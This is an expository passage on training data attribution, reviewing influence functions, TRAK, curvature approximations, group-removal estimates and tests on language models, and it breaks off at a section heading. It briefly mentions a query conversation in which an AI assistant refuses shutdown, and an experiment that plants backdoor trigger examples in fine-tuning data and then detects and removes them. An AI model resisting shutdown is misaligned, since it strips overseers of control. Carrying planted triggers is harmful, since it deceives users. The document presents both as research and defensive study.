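A simplification that adds little error to the curvature can still do most of the damage to the scores. After 10 epochs, switching to Gauss-Newton accounted for only 4% of the curvature error but 72% of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, that switch hardly mattered, and ignoring the interactions between layers lowered LDS the most. The gaps between the five versions also narrowed as training converged.

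Hong and colleagues warn that the ordering may not hold for larger models. They avoided damping by discarding every direction with curvature below 0.0001, and they didn't test other cut-offs.

Experiments on larger networks also support using more accurate curvature estimates. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it with a few hundred iterations of a solver like LiSSA. EK-FAC's approximation also speeds up the solver's progress in low-curvature directions. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, ASTRA raised the LDS from 0.25 to 0.6 when scores were averaged over several trained models. EK-FAC makes further simplifications for this network's convolutional layers, which left more room for improvement than in other kinds of network.

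In another experiment, on two simpler image datasets, keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS. Low-curvature directions are slow to compute, and damping easily suppresses them, but they evidently carry much of the information about influence.

### Projecting gradients into fewer dimensions

Another way to save computation is to shrink the gradients. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, treats a neural network as a much smaller logistic regression. It works in five steps:

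1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it from $p$ numbers to a much smaller number $k$. Random projections approximately preserve the dot products between gradients.
3. Compute influence scores in this smaller regression.
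4. Repeat with several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and combine the results.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

Let $\phi_i$ be the projected gradient of example $i$, $\Phi$ the matrix of all the projected training gradients and $p_i$ the probability that the model assigns to the example's correct label. The score from a single model is

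$$\tau_i = \phi(q)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \, (1 - p_i)$$

The matrix to invert now has $k^2$ entries instead of $p^2$. The last factor gives more weight to examples that the model still gets wrong. As with datamodels, training on random subsets in step 4 helps with duplicated examples.

In image and text classification, TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. The developer still has to train a few models and compute a gradient for every example in each one.

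TRAK omits the division by one minus the leverage because Park and colleagues found that it made little difference. This finding need not conflict with the results for rescaled influence functions, because the average leverage in the projected regression is about $k/n$, which is small when there are many more examples than projected dimensions. The LDS also measures only ranking, so the division would barely change it if all the leverages were similar.

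### What TRAK gets right and wrong

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analysed how much error the first three steps introduce. It compared TRAK's scores with exact leave-one-out effects in two extreme cases, where the query is either identical to the training example or independent of the training data.

They proved that the leave-one-out formula in step 3 adds very little error, but that the linear approximation in step 1 can be wrong by as much as the influence itself. In a simulation with 200 parameters, this approximation made the scores for identical queries roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times too large, though the examples that mattered most still tended to get the highest scores.

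Projection can do more harm, because it shrinks the scores of influential examples more than those of unrelated ones. Reducing the gradients from $d$ parameters to $k$ dimensions multiplies an influential example's score by about $k/d$ and an unrelated example's score by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions therefore divides the influential example's score by about four and the unrelated one's by about two.

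The table shows how this affected the simulation. Each ratio is the 5th percentile of the scores for identical queries divided by the 95th percentile for independent queries, ignoring signs. A ratio above 1 means that even weak scores for identical queries exceed nearly all scores for independent queries.

| Stage | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
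| Projected to 75% of the dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projected to 50% | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.42 |

TRAK can therefore separate highly influential examples from irrelevant ones if $k$ is large enough, but its exact ranking is unreliable. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples. Deep networks usually have more, and TRAK keeps only a tiny fraction of the dimensions. Its LDS was still high on these networks, although we might expect it to fail there based on the theory alone. Averaging over several models, which the main analysis leaves out, may help. The gradients of real networks may also vary mostly along a small number of directions, so that a projection loses less than it does in the simulation.

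### Projection for language models

For large language models, even the random projection takes a lot of memory and compute. To reduce the gradient of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs to 4,096 numbers, an ordinary random matrix would need about four billion entries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) presents LoGra, which, like K-FAC, uses the fact that a layer's gradient is built from products of its inputs and its output gradients. LoGra projects these two parts separately before multiplying them, so it needs only two 64-by-1,000 matrices to produce the 4,096 numbers. This restricts the choice of projections and may discard some of the low-curvature directions that mattered in the ASTRA experiments. In tests that removed data and retrained, LoGra was about as accurate as methods that need more compute, and it ran on models with billions of parameters.

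*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) presents TrackStar, which stores a projected gradient for every training example and estimates the Hessian in one pass over the data. With a model of 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million short texts (160 billion tokens), TrackStar could score every text for each query without first narrowing the search by matching words. The computation grows in proportion to model size and dataset size, and the stored gradients can be reused for all later queries.

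### Removing groups of examples

To estimate the effect of removing a group, most methods add up the scores of its members. The numbers 1, 2 and 6 show why this can go wrong:

| Removed | Real change in the mean | Influence function | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | -1.5 | -1 | -1.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 2 and 6 | -2 | -0.67 | -1 |

The rescaled scores are exact for each number but add up to only half the effect of removing both, because each accounts for the curvature lost with its own example but not with the other. In general, removing $m$ of $n$ numbers changes the mean by $n/(n-m)$ times the summed influence. When a tenth of the data is removed, the summed influence is only 10% too small, so the error is modest if the removed examples resemble the rest.

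Summing influence scores can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a group of examples. Suppose ten identical examples are the only ones that affect a parameter $\theta$. Each has a target value of 5 and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 5)^2$, and a weak regularisation penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ pulls the parameter towards zero. The fitted value is 4.95. Removing all ten examples lets it fall to 0, but the summed influence predicts a fall of only 0.05, and the rescaled scores predict almost the same. Each example fits so well that its gradient is tiny, and its score doesn't account for the removal of the other nine.

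Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum of the rescaled scores stays close to a full Newton step for the group if the gradients and curvatures of different examples point in nearly unrelated directions. Near-duplicates violate this condition. The bound on the difference between the sum and the Newton step grows with the square of the number of removed examples.

Several researchers have tried to account for interactions between training examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) develops estimators for the influence of whole groups of examples and uses EK-FAC or low-rank projections to apply them to large models.

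*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) starts by describing the summed score as an average. Each member of a group of $m$ examples gives one point, which is the parameters the influence function would predict if all $m$ examples were copies of that member. The ordinary group estimate is the mean of these points. For the group of 2 and 6, the points are 3.67 and 1, and their mean is 2.33, which corresponds to the predicted change of $-0.67$.

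The mean doesn't show how much the members' scores differ. A group score near zero may come from examples that all have little effect, or from strong effects that cancel out. Bregman information measures this spread, and for a single query it is half the variance of the members' scores. On a logistic regression and two neural networks, groups with a larger spread tended to have larger errors.

Their correction divides the group into clusters with similar effects. It keeps the direction in which each cluster would move the parameters, but recalculates how far to move along it after subtracting the curvature of the removed examples. For 2 and 6, subtracting the curvature is enough to give the exact answer of $-2$, because there is only one parameter and so only one direction.

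Choi and colleagues measured accuracy by $R^2$, which reaches 1 when the predictions match the reference values exactly. Correcting only the length of the overall change already improved on the ordinary sum in all three models. Using two clusters raised the median $R^2$ further:

| Model | Share of data removed | One cluster | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
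| Small network, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Clustering the raw gradients by ordinary distance worked about as well as using the curvature and cut the clustering time on MNIST from 59 seconds to 0.3 seconds.

The reference values came from the PBRF, so the results show that the correction improves predictions of a local change around the trained model. A model retrained from scratch may behave differently. The removed groups were random samples, which ordinary sums already ranked well. The harder case of removing all the near-duplicates of one example remains untested.

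## Why influence functions disagree with retraining in neural networks

When Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning, they showed that the estimates matched retraining for a small convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) varied the depth, width, regularisation and type of network, and found that the estimates often agreed poorly with retraining.

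### The fragility results

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because the networks were small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the final parameters and measured the change in loss on the test example with the highest loss. For a network with one layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Approximating the inverse Hessian made little difference.

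The next experiments used larger networks on images. The table gives the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss, calculated over the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. All the networks used weight decay.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
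| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlation also depended on the images chosen. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it fell sharply for training images with low influence scores. Training without weight decay lowered the correlation to 0.35 for the small network on MNIST, but raised it from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

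On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between influence estimates and retraining results for two test images. But the retraining results were themselves unreliable. When they trained the network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. Removing one of 1.2 million training images could easily change the loss by less than that.

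Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning and called for better estimators. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues wrote that the reason for this fragility was still unclear, and examined the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate the estimates.

### Five sources of disagreement

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement into five parts by turning leave-one-out retraining into an influence function one change at a time.

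The **warm-start gap** comes from where retraining begins. Leave-one-out retraining normally starts from the original random parameters, which is a cold start. An influence function describes changes near the trained model, so it is closer to a warm start, where retraining continues from the trained parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. One training example has its lowest loss when $a + b = 2$, and another when $a = 2$. Training on both leads to $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. If we then remove the second example and continue training, the parameters stay the same because $a + b$ is already 2. If we start again from zero without it, gradient descent raises both parameters equally and stops at $a = 1$ and $b = 1$.

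The **proximity gap** comes from damping. The added term $\lambda I$ penalizes moving the parameters away from their trained values, and it limits movement most in low-curvature directions.

The **non-convergence gap** arises when training stops before reaching a minimum. Comparing the original model with the retrained one then mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of further training. Suppose we are fitting the mean of 1, 2 and 6, and training stops at 2 instead of 3. Continuing to the minimum without the 6 lowers the estimate to 1.5, a fall of 0.5. But continuing with the 6 would have raised it to 3, so removing the 6 lowers the final estimate by 1.5.

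**Linearisation error** comes from approximating a curved response with a straight line, and it grows with the size of the change. **Solver error** comes from computing the inverse Hessian product only approximately, for example by cutting a series short.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because each is the difference between the answers to two different questions, while the last two are errors in answering a single question.

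### How large each part is

Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full dataset, then removed 20 random examples, one at a time. For each removal, they trained a network at every stage between cold-start retraining and the influence function. They measured each part of the disagreement as the average distance between the outputs of networks at neighbouring stages.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
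|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumours | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
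| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The rows aren't comparable because the outputs have different scales. Within each neural network, the three gaps together are far larger than the two errors, although the proximity gap is sometimes tiny. The transformer has the largest errors, but they make up only about 5% of its row's total. The parts can partly cancel, so their sum is an upper limit on the total disagreement.

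These results are for removing single examples. On a two-layer MNIST network, removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. Longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts of the disagreement. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

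Bae and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier study in two ways. They saw no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts, and they found large warm-start gaps, whereas Basu and colleagues had found similar results from cold and warm starts. The training conditions may explain some of this. Bae and colleagues point out that earlier studies used strong regularisation and trained to convergence, which makes the warm-start and non-convergence gaps smaller.

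### The proximal Bregman response function

If the gaps reflect different questions, we can ask which question an influence function does answer. Bae and colleagues' answer is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, and $f(\theta, x_j)$ the network's output on example $j$. The PBRF is the solution to

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(\theta, x_j), f(\theta_s, x_j)\big) + \epsilon \, \ell(\theta, z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$$

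The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training set. The second changes the weight of example $z_i$, with $\epsilon = -1/n$ for removal. The third comes from damping and penalises changes in the parameters.

$D_j$ is a Bregman divergence. If $\ell_j(y)$ is the loss on example $j$ when the network outputs $y$, and $y_s$ is the trained network's output, then

$$D_j(y, y_s) = \ell_j(y) - \ell_j(y_s) - \nabla \ell_j(y_s)^\top (y - y_s)$$

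This is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at $y_s$. It is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual loss functions are, even though the loss is not convex in the parameters. For the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$, it equals $\frac{1}{2}(y - y_s)^2$, which does not depend on the true label $t$. In effect, the first term trains the network to reproduce its own earlier predictions.

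This is why the PBRF doesn't need a converged model. At $\epsilon = 0$, the first and third terms are both zero at $\theta_s$ and can't go lower, so $\theta_s$ is a minimum of the new objective even if it wasn't a minimum of the training loss. We can then differentiate as in the ordinary derivation, but with the curvature of the new objective. The ordinary Hessian includes the curvature of the network itself, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the first term of the PBRF that slope is zero at $\theta_s$, which leaves exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. The spring adds $\lambda I$, so

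$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z_i)$$

This is the damped influence function that researchers already used. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats it as the exact influence for the PBRF instead of an approximation to the original formula. Predicting the effect of full removal still requires extrapolating linearly to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

Estimating the mean of 1, 2 and 6 shows that the PBRF differs from the effect of retraining. Suppose training stops when the estimate is 2, and we use no damping. Removing the 6 then lowers the estimate by 2 under the PBRF, while the influence function predicts a fall of 1.33. Training to convergence gives an estimate of 3 with the 6 and 1.5 without it, so the actual effect of retraining is a fall of 1.5.

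For networks trained on MNIST, the next table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the changes in test loss predicted by influence functions and those measured in three ways:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | -0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | -0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | -0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | -0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

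With only 20 removals per network, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be chance. The correlation with the PBRF is much too strong to be chance, though it is weaker for rankings, where LeNet's was only 0.52.

The removed examples were also chosen at random, whereas Basu and colleagues mostly tested those with the highest influence scores. They found that influence functions agree less with retraining for less influential examples, which may help explain why the correlations are so much lower here.

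### Is the different question still useful?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions aren't necessarily fragile, because they accurately estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining. They think a measure of influence should leave out the effect of further training.

They tested this by retraining twice from the trained parameters, once with the example and once without it, and taking the difference. On four small networks, this raised the correlation with influence scores from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the disagreement with warm-start retraining therefore came from the further training. The cold-start results in the table have a similar problem, because those networks trained for 50% more epochs than the original.

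The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss. In the example with parameters $a$ and $b$, the second training example makes $a$ equal 2 instead of 1. But the final model fits this training example perfectly, so the example's gradient is zero, and so are its influence score and PBRF effect. Explaining why the model learned $a = 2$ requires the cold-start result.

A developer deciding what data to collect for the next model, or whether to delete a contributor's data and retrain, also needs to know the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues list data poisoning among the possible uses of the PBRF, but if an attacker plants examples before training starts, the attack's success depends on the whole training run.

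Local sensitivity can be enough for finding examples to inspect. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a small MNIST training set and ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions gave similar results. Both did much better than random inspection, but the experiment didn't compare them with simpler methods, such as inspecting the examples with the highest loss.

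Local sensitivity also matters when a developer plans to adjust the existing model. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) corrected wrong predictions by fine-tuning on influential examples for at most 50 steps. In one version, they relabelled the 50 examples that most supported the wrong prediction with the query's correct label. For a BERT language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, this worked much better than relabelling random examples from the wrongly predicted class. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

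### Influence fades as retraining continues

Schioppa and colleagues have a different explanation for the disagreement with retraining. They proved that influence functions don't need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), a small change in an example's weight creates a new stationary point nearby. The usual formula predicts where that point is, but retraining isn't guaranteed to end there.

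They argue that the main obstacle is the divergence between training runs. Suppose two runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but one gives an example a slightly different weight, $\epsilon$. Let $S$ be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. Under certain smoothness conditions, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

$$C \epsilon S \left(1 + e^{2AS}\right)$$

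where $C$ measures how strongly the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move. A bound like this can be far too pessimistic, but in experiments with BERT and a ResNet the distance did grow exponentially. An influence function assumes that the change stays proportional to $\epsilon$, which becomes unrealistic as the runs separate.

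Schioppa and colleagues tested influence scores by slightly reducing the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and continuing training from a checkpoint. They kept the batch order fixed and measured the loss on 16 test examples after each step. For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and also declined. They concluded that researchers should test influence functions on short fine-tuning runs, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake.

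### What later work found

Later results suggest this conclusion is too strong. Two runs can diverge even when the average over many runs is predictable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* makes this argument about noisy leave-one-out results. It also derives influence functions as a limit of unrolling, without assuming convexity.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* compared influence functions with retraining on 100 random halves of each dataset, averaging the results over seeds. For GPT-2, a small language model, this required fine-tuning 1,000 models. With the ASTRA solver, influence functions reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged the influence scores over several trained models. They suggest that this averaging makes up for the false assumption of a single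 minimum, which is also the source of the warm-start gap. These results show that influence functions can predict the effects of large changes to the data, but not that they rank individual examples accurately.

ASTRA's improvement over EK-FAC also shows that solver error is not always small. Bae and colleagues found a small error when they ran their solver for 5,000 or 10,000 iterations and repeated the calculation five times, but methods that use less compute can have much larger errors.

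By 2026 the PBRF had become a standard way to justify influence functions for neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a version without the unrealistic assumptions. Researchers still disagree about what to test influence functions against. *Groups Don't Move as One* uses the PBRF, while *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* uses retraining.

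### Choosing the damping

A developer can't use agreement with the PBRF to choose the damping strength $\lambda$, because each value of $\lambda$ defines a different PBRF. Stronger damping tends to improve the match by reducing the linearisation and solver errors, but it also widens the proximity gap with retraining.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested several attribution methods against 50 retrained models in each setting. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between datasets and models. Damping also explained why TRAK's LDS could fall when it kept more gradient dimensions. With suitable damping, more dimensions gave a higher LDS.

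Tuning the damping by LDS takes many retrained models, which defeats the purpose of using influence functions. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that needs only the original model. Let $g$ be the query's gradient and $F$ an approximation to the Hessian built from the training gradients. For each candidate $\lambda$, compute

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = g^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-k} F g$$

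The value of $\xi$ ranges from 0 to 1, and is close to 1 when damping is so strong that the inverse treats all directions almost alike, and low when a few low-curvature directions dominate. The rule averages $\xi$ over a set of queries and chooses the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5. Wang and colleagues derived $\xi$ from a condition under which more damping improves a close relative of the LDS, but they chose 0.5 as the target because it worked in their experiments. Across six combinations of data, model and projection size, the rule generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often came close to the best value.

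Wang and colleagues also found that the LDS depended on which checkpoint they used to compute the scores. For a small MNIST network, the best checkpoint came after only five epochs, even though longer training should narrow the non-convergence gap, which we might expect to improve the scores. They leave the reason as an open question.

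## Tests of influence functions on language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters and examined them mostly by reading the top-ranked training texts. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. This suggested that larger models generalise from more abstract similarities. But a reader can find a plausible link between many pairs of texts. Grosse and colleagues had also checked their scores only against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not against retraining.

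Later studies used stricter tests. Some checked whether the top-ranked texts contained what the model had to learn, some removed those texts and retrained the model, and some used the ranking to change the model's behaviour. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that these tests address separate questions and that evidence on one doesn't settle the others.

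### Recovering sentences with a known feature

*Under the Influence* compares small GPT-2-type models trained on a full corpus with models trained on the same corpus minus the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. It keeps only the queries that the full-corpus model gets right and the other model gets wrong, so the removed sentences probably made the difference. It then measures precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences that contain the construction or fact.

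The queries came in pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels most of what the two versions share.

With the largest training corpus, the best influence method had 86% precision for sentences like "There are few cars". Its precision was at most 51% for questions like "Which girls ran?" and for words like "anymore" that need a negative context, and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, precision was at most 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was always the weakest.

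Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with "boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The researchers counted a sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both, although they had also removed many single-entity sentences before retraining, so the precision for facts may understate how much of the top-ranked text was relevant. Some top results were less useful, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a very short text.

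The subtraction also needs an incorrect version of the query, which a developer investigating a real output may not have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for three of the five kinds of query, but not for reflexives or words like "anymore".

### Comparison with keyword search

BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it can't detect what a particular model learned from a text. It also takes far less compute than influence functions.

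In *Under the Influence*, BM25 had a precision of 100% on reflexives. The two versions of each query differ only in a word like "himself", so the subtraction turns BM25 into a search for the word that defines the construction. BM25 matched the best influence method on the questions and did worse on everything else. On facts, it did much better when it used the correct sentence alone, without the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so with the subtraction BM25 gave similar scores to sentences about France whether or not they mentioned Paris.

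*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC on six small language models, using 100 prompts and 100,000 documents. For OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents, whereas unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%. When Anders and colleagues dropped the Hessian and used only gradients, the overlap fell to 1%.

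Scoring the documents for one prompt with EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 GPUs, so Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to make a shortlist and EK-FAC to rank it. But only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 documents were among BM25's top 1,000, so a 1,000-document shortlist would miss most of them.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, advise against this kind of shortcut. They compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Rankings based on gradients, keywords and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) agreed only weakly with one another, so Schoenegger and Roth recommend making the shortlist with a method that uses the same kind of information as the final ranking.

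### Invented facts and confident predictions

Comparing two rankings doesn't show which one is right. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test with known answers by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, the model learned new functions that always return the same value, and in the other it learned arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The facts appeared nowhere else, so the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents.

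Yu and colleagues wrote $N$ differently worded documents for each fact and measured a method's recall, the share of those documents it placed in its top $N$. With 50 facts, a random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 50 | below 0.1 | 0.45 |

These results are for the function task. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents written in the same format as the queries but about irrelevant functions. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero for every $N$, and EK-FAC's also fell. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the unusual function names and the distinctive words in each rule.

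Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training loss. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for a token that the model predicts with probability $p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1 - p) \, \nabla \ell_{\text{log-odds}}$$

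Suppose a document states that a function returns v2, and the trained model predicts "v2" there with probability 0.999. Cross-entropy multiplies that token's log-odds gradient by 0.001. For an irrelevant word that the model predicts with probability 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8.

This makes sense during training, because the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts. But it causes trouble for attribution when the model is confident about "v2" because it learned the fact from this document. The usual document score averages over all the tokens, so the few that state the fact have little effect on it. Repeating a fact across documents may make this worse by giving the model more chances to become confident about it.

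Yu and colleagues made two changes. They computed the gradients with log-odds, and they scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. For TRAK, the first change means dropping the factor $(1 - p_i)$ from its formula. The next table shows the recall of plain gradient similarity on the function task, with 50 documents per fact and as many distractors as fact documents:

| Tokens counted | Cross-entropy | Log-odds |
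|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A random ranking would also score 0.01 here, so the original method did no better than chance. Across all the tasks and dataset sizes, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar, 72 for gradient similarity, and amounts in between for four other methods. The best number of tokens varied and was higher for the sorting rules than for the functions. A developer without known answers would have no direct way to choose this number.

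The corrected score no longer estimates the effect of slightly reweighting a document, because the model was still trained with cross-entropy. But it may better predict the effect of removing many documents at once, where ordinary influence scores can badly underestimate the joint effect of near-duplicates.

### Removing top-ranked texts and retraining

Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts and texts that support them. They removed the highest-ranked training texts, retrained with eight seeds and measured how far factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method had found texts the model depended on. When they removed the most texts, the log-odds correction increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the fall rose from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity. Most of the improvement came from the loss, and counting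 only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six points.

This kind of test takes a lot of compute because each query needs its own retrained models. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes retraining from scratch for only four queries, after removing the top 20, 50 or 100 texts for each. The removed texts made up at most 0.6% of the training set.

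In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this cost by treating a whole grammatical phenomenon as one query. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 phenomena, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly and ranked the rest with EK-FAC. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the same initialisation and data order.

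Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon in all five models. The average extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the selected ones. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by a median of only 0.3.

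These results support the view that indirectly relevant sentences teach the model grammar. But they are for large groups of sentences, so they don't show whether individual sentences are ranked correctly. The largest falls were also mostly for phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

The result of a removal test also depends on which behaviour the scores measure. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after giving some training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. They measured detection with a number that is 1 when all the corrupted examples rank first. For wrong answers, four gradient-based methods reached 0.64 to 0.94 when the scores measured the model's preference for the answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when the scores measured the loss on the explanation. For mismatched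 explanations, the explanation loss worked better.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, scored 0.872 at finding these examples when it used the answer token's raw score, and 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response. TRAK scored only 0.193, and a random order scored 0.105. Removing the top tenth of examples in TracIn's better ranking and retraining the model cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

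### Using the ranking to change behaviour

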